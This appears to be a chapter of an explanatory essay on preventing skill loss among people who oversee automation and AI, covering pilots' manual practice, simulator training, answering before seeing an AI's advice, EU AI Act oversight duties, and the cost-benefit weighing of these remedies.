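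The best evidence that practice and design can keep people capable comes from similar machines that had different effects. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, the AI tutor that gave answers lowered exam scores, while the one that gave hints did not. Long-haul and short-haul pilots both have autopilots, but short-haul pilots, who land more often, fly more precisely by hand. These differences would be hard to explain if a machine's capability alone determined how much skill people lose.

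This view also requires less skill than it may seem to. Ruth only has to be good enough to handle the failures her controller leaves her, not as good as she was when she corrected the valve twice a shift. The important questions are how little practice is enough for that and what it costs.

### Practice on the real process

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Ruth might set the valve herself for half an hour on a calm night. This would give her practice in judging the reactor's delay. She would also have to know the reactor's state to control it, so she would start the rest of her shift better informed.

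Some operators would probably welcome the chance to run the process by hand. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought skill mattered to people partly because it let them know they could cope. She considered the job one of the worst kinds when it lacked that skill, because it was boring yet carried responsibility.

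Airlines have gone furthest with this idea, but pilots still fly by hand very little. *Manual Flight Operations*, by RASG-PA, a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that manual flight averaged less than five minutes of total flight time at three large airlines. If that means five minutes per flight, and two pilots share the flying equally, a long-haul pilot with ten flights a month gets about 25 minutes of practice a month, and a short-haul pilot with 53 flights gets a little over two hours.

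The FAA, the US regulator, has encouraged more hand-flying for over a decade. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and asked airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when their workload was low. EASA (2013), the European regulator, issued a similar reminder. Both documents were voluntary.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) went further and advised airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. It also listed manoeuvres that the agency had recently added to the required training, including stall recovery and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, both of which the crew of flight 447 had needed.

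The agency recommends practising with different parts of the automation switched off, which exercises different skills. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the computer's steering instructions practises handling the aircraft. If she turns off the instructions too, she also has to work out where the aircraft should go. Casner and colleagues found that pilots had more trouble with this cognitive work than with handling the aircraft, so it probably deserves more of the practice. An FAA safety handout cites their study as showing that cognitive skills erode quickly without practice. But the researchers tested pilots' current ability and didn't follow them over time, so the study can't show how quickly those skills erode.

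Nobody seems to know how much hand-flying is enough. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is also advisory, warns airlines against quotas such as ten hours a month unless validated scientific evidence supports them. A pilot who hand-flies for five minutes a flight would need 120 flights a month to meet that quota. The agency prefers to let captains decide case by case, considering the weather, the traffic and how tired the crew is. This is safer than a quota that pushes a tired pilot to fly by hand in a storm, but it also lets a pilot who lacks confidence keep leaving the autopilot on.

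Automated take-off could leave pilots with even less practice at flying by hand. In *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, Daleo (2026) describes what appears to be the first automated take-off system for commercial passenger jets. According to the 2022 guidance, pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, so airlines that adopt such a system may have to provide some of that practice in other ways.

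### Practising for surprises

Ruth needs a simulator to learn what to do when the controller runs out of cooling, because half an hour of practice on a calm night won't teach her that. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process. Learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Learning to recognise a fault from changes over time requires one that shows those changes, because a picture of the control panel shows only a single moment.

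Even realistic simulator training can leave people unprepared for surprises if they know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots had to practise regularly. Each pilot faced every emergency both as presented in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar versions, but when an emergency surprised them, their responses were less appropriate and varied a lot from pilot to pilot.

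The same pilots took part in both conditions, so differences in ability can't explain the result. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots had practised responding to emergencies but not recognising them. An instructor who announces an engine failure has already diagnosed it for the pilot. But surprise may worsen anyone's performance, regardless of training, so this study can't show that less predictable training would help.

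In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two small groups of airline pilots to deal with control problems in a simulator. One group practised in a predictable order, and the other faced varied problems without knowing which would come next. The second group did better in a later surprise test. This is good evidence that unpredictable practice carries over to a new problem, but the test came too soon after the training to show how long the benefit lasts.

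In its 2022 guidance, the FAA points out that pilots know many of the required hand-flown exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without steering instructions, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. These changes need not require more simulator time, but instructors have to prepare more scenarios and keep them secret.

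In a broader reform, competency-based training, instructors judge pilots on nine general abilities, such as workload management and problem solving, as well as on set manoeuvres. According to FlightGlobal's *FAA to study ‘competency-based’ pilot training methods*, the method is widely accepted outside the United States, while the FAA supports its principles but plans to study it further in 2026. Pilot unions have warned against adopting it too quickly. Mike Miller of Boeing, which sells training, argues that a pilot who manages her workload well during an electrical fault should be able to do the same during an unforeseen fault. This is plausible but needs testing, because the pilots in the 2013 study had trouble even with familiar emergencies when these took an unfamiliar form.

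### Returning control at intervals

Practice can also restore attention. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants work for three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. The automation again missed some engine faults.

In the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the faults that the automation missed. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes and handed it back. In another group, only people who had monitored poorly took over. The remaining participants never took over the task. The first two groups caught significantly more of the automation's failures afterwards than before.

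The improvement lasted through the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment, but a night shift is much longer. The experiment measured monitoring, so it can't show that ten minutes of manual work preserves skill. But it does suggest that Ruth's half-hour at the valve could make her more attentive to the controller for a while afterwards, which simulator practice on another day wouldn't do. If so, that half-hour would be more useful early in the shift than at the end.

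A machine that initiated practice handovers would need to time them carefully. Bainbridge cited work by Ephrath and Young suggesting that people take time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. If the controller gave Ruth the valve while she was answering another alarm, it would create the kind of sudden takeover that the practice was supposed to prepare her for.

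Planted errors keep people looking without handing over control. Airport security software, for example, can insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving a reviewer a break, a different task or retraining if she misses them. They acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use in performance reviews. Bainbridge warned against making the machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling people that some errors are tests should reduce that problem, since they can then distinguish planted errors from real ones afterwards.

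### Automating information more than decisions

Designers can also leave people part of the ordinary work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided a task into four stages and argued that designers could choose a different level of automation for each one. Ruth's reactor might look like this:

| Stage | What the machine does | What Ruth does |
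| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Collects all the readings | Checks any that seem odd |
| Analysing it | Predicts the temperature over the next hour | Works out what the trend means |
| Choosing an action | Suggests several valve settings, or none | Chooses one |
| Carrying it out | Moves the valve | Checks the result |

Using their model, they recommended heavily automating the first two stages if the automation was reliable, but being more cautious about automating choices where a mistake could have severe consequences. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's finding that people recovered better from a failure if they had kept some of the decision-making.

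*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared aids that recommend a choice with aids that only organise information. Eighteen participants decided which military unit should engage which target. Reliable automation made their decisions faster. When a generally reliable aid gave bad support, accuracy fell further if the aid recommended a choice than if it only organised information. This difference was absent when the aid was less reliable. That fits the work on complacency, because people have more reason to think for themselves when advice is often wrong.

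The participants were new to the task and used the aids only briefly, so the experiment tests reliance on the machine rather than loss of skill over years. The long-term case for leaving decisions with people therefore rests on the reasoning that people keep the skills they practise. The drawback is easier to see, because if the controller chooses better valve settings than Ruth does, the plant loses output on every ordinary night that she chooses them.

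Good displays may also reduce how much operators learn. Bainbridge cited memory research in which people remembered information better when they had thought about its meaning, and wondered whether a display that saved operators that thinking would have this effect. A graph that shows the cause of every temperature change could make Ruth's night easier but leave her with less knowledge to draw on when the graph is wrong.

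### Deciding before the AI does

In much office and clinical work, people can answer before they see the AI's answer. A radiologist, for example, can record her own reading of a scan first. Singh and colleagues list this among the methods institutions already use, along with AI-free work areas and a minimum number of cases that someone must complete unaided before getting access to AI. They report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

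Trials have tested how design affects accuracy more often than how it affects skill. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the AI's answer and explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

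Answering first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists interpret X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer but found the advice less useful.

Having radiologists answer before they see the AI's answer can harm patients, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a radiologist who sees its answer first rejects two of its ten errors and three of its 90 correct answers. If she gives the right answer whenever she rejects an error, she gets 89 cases right. If answering first makes her reject four errors but also nine correct answers, she gets only 85 right. She catches twice as many errors but is less accurate overall, because the AI gives far more correct answers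 than wrong ones.

A more recent paper, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), reports a trial in which extra effort improved work done with AI. In the trial, 297 workers each wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. During the first brief, a randomly chosen group had to specify their goals and divide up the task before the assistant produced a draft. They wrote better briefs than the others, though they found the work more demanding and the assistant less helpful.

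The group that had used the prompts still wrote better briefs and gave the assistant clearer instructions when the prompts were removed for the second brief. Three days later, they also seemed to remember the topics better. They had learned something about working with AI, but the assistant was available throughout, so we can't tell from the trial whether they would have written better without it.

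Kewenig and colleagues cite other experiments that did measure unaided performance. In one, students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without it. In another, people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort during practice, yet later wrote better letters on their own than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors.

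The second result means effort during practice isn't always a good measure of learning. An example can teach people if they can see what makes it good, as the customer-support agents could when they read suggested replies. There is less evidence that hints improve skill, since the Turkish students who received them did no better in the exam than those without AI.

On quiet nights, Ruth predicts what the controller will do, which is a version of answering first. If she wrote down a prediction every hour, a large difference between it and the controller's actual setting could also alert her to a hidden fault, such as a blocked pipe. This would take a few minutes without reducing output.

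### Faults that nobody has rehearsed

All practice is limited because trainers can rehearse only the faults they have thought of. Few instructors, for example, would have simulated the fault in an October 2025 incident that FlightGlobal describes. A JetBlue Airbus A320 entered an uncontrolled descent because of a problem with a flight-control computer, which Airbus said solar radiation might have affected.

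Bainbridge raised this objection herself and concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of a specific response to each fault. Operators can practise diagnosing problems from the information they have, including rare faults that only the trainer knows about. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

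Some responses help even before anyone has found the cause of a problem. Ruth could learn to stop feeding raw material into the reactor whenever the temperature rises unexpectedly, which would slow many kinds of runaway reaction. Bainbridge called this buying time with well-practised manual responses. It works only if trainers understand the process well enough to know the response is safe across the likely failures. The copilot on flight 447 may have felt that pulling up the nose was safe, but it made his problem much worse.

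Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can all worsen the problem they are meant to solve if their designers treat human variability as a defect. Real work never quite matches what a designer imagined, so people have to adapt to make it succeed. A remedy that makes them more uniform takes away some of their ability to adapt.

In one study, anaesthetists received a new computerised monitoring system. To see rapid changes in blood pressure, staff had to reconfigure the screen before each operation, and they did it so often that they began to call the result the "normal" screen. The system worked because they adapted it. Training everyone to use it exactly as designed might have made operations less safe.

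Their other main example supports training more than they suggest. Before two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training to fly it, and pilots didn't know about software that could push the nose down. Hollnagel and Dekker say this denied pilots the chance to extend their abilities. Their objection therefore applies much more to training that drills one approved response than to varied and surprising practice. They also argue from cases and don't compare workplaces that used these remedies with workplaces that didn't.

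They recommend asking the people who do the work what gets in their way, including which of their employer's demands is the stupidest. Ruth might answer that she has to fill in a log during the only quiet half-hour when she could practise.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

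These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a change to the law has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Aircraft and cars have their own safety laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

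Neither article requires anyone to test whether the overseer can do the task without AI. A hospital could comply by training a radiologist to understand and override her diagnostic aid, even if she could no longer read a difficult scan alone. Mitchell and colleagues also complain that such rules take little account of whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them.

Older industries test people's skills more directly. US airline pilots must show they can fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including an instrument approach with a simulated engine failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires licensed reactor operators to pass an operating test every year. These are the closest existing rules to a test of manual takeover, but the pilots' exercises are often predictable.

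Regulators can also refuse to let a company rely on one person. Some manufacturers and airlines want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. A study EASA published in 2025 concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that this is as safe as flying with two pilots. The main concerns included that the pilot on duty might suddenly fall ill, become fatigued, or make mistakes with no colleague there to check for them. A resting pilot may also be slow and confused for some time after waking.

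The autopilot already flies the cruise, so pilots would lose little manual practice from the change. But it would remove a second person who might notice a problem or help to understand it. On flight 447, two copilots were at the controls, and the captain still returned from his rest too late to help. Better training wouldn't prepare a sleeping pilot to take over in seconds.

### When each remedy is worth its cost

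The comparison that showed when Ruth is worth keeping can also show when she is worth training. Practice pays if

n × Δr × H > k

where n (failures a year) and H (the harm that a rescue avoids) are as before, Δr is the increase in her chance of a successful rescue, and k is the yearly cost of the practice, including any accidents it causes.

Suppose an operator practises at the valve for half an hour in each of her 200 shifts a year, and this raises her chance of handling a failure from 50% to 90%. At $60 an hour in lost efficiency, the practice costs the plant $6,000 a year. If there are two failures a year and each would cause $500,000 of harm, it saves $400,000 a year. With one failure in twenty years, it saves $10,000 a year, which is still more than it costs. But if practising also caused one accident of the same size every hundred years, its cost would rise to $11,000 a year and the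 plant would do better without it. A simulator programme at $60,000 a year would avoid that risk, but with one failure in twenty years it would pay only if each rescue avoided more than $3 million of harm.

A company that compares these figures may leave out harm to its neighbours, and it may not get the full benefit if a trained operator changes jobs. The conditions below count everyone's costs:

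| Remedy | Worth its cost when | Poor value when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual work on the real process | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse | A small slip can cause serious harm |
| Simulator practice with surprises | Failures are rare but very costly, and people have time to act | The process can stop safely by itself |
| Returning control at intervals | People neglect the machine because they have other tasks | Handing over is risky, or the machine can't choose a quiet moment |
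| Automating information but not decisions | People choose nearly as well as the machine, and wrong advice is dangerous | The machine chooses much better, or there are only seconds to decide |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Unaided skill matters, or the AI is often wrong in ways that people can recognise | The AI is far more accurate and people reject its good advice |
| Hints instead of answers | Someone is learning a task that she will later have to do alone | An expert needs a quick answer and gets enough practice elsewhere |

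A company can apply a remedy to only part of its work. A radiologist could read one scan in ten before seeing the machine's answer, which would limit the loss of accuracy and give her regular practice. Every few months, the department could compare her unaided readings with the final diagnoses and raise the share if she was getting worse.
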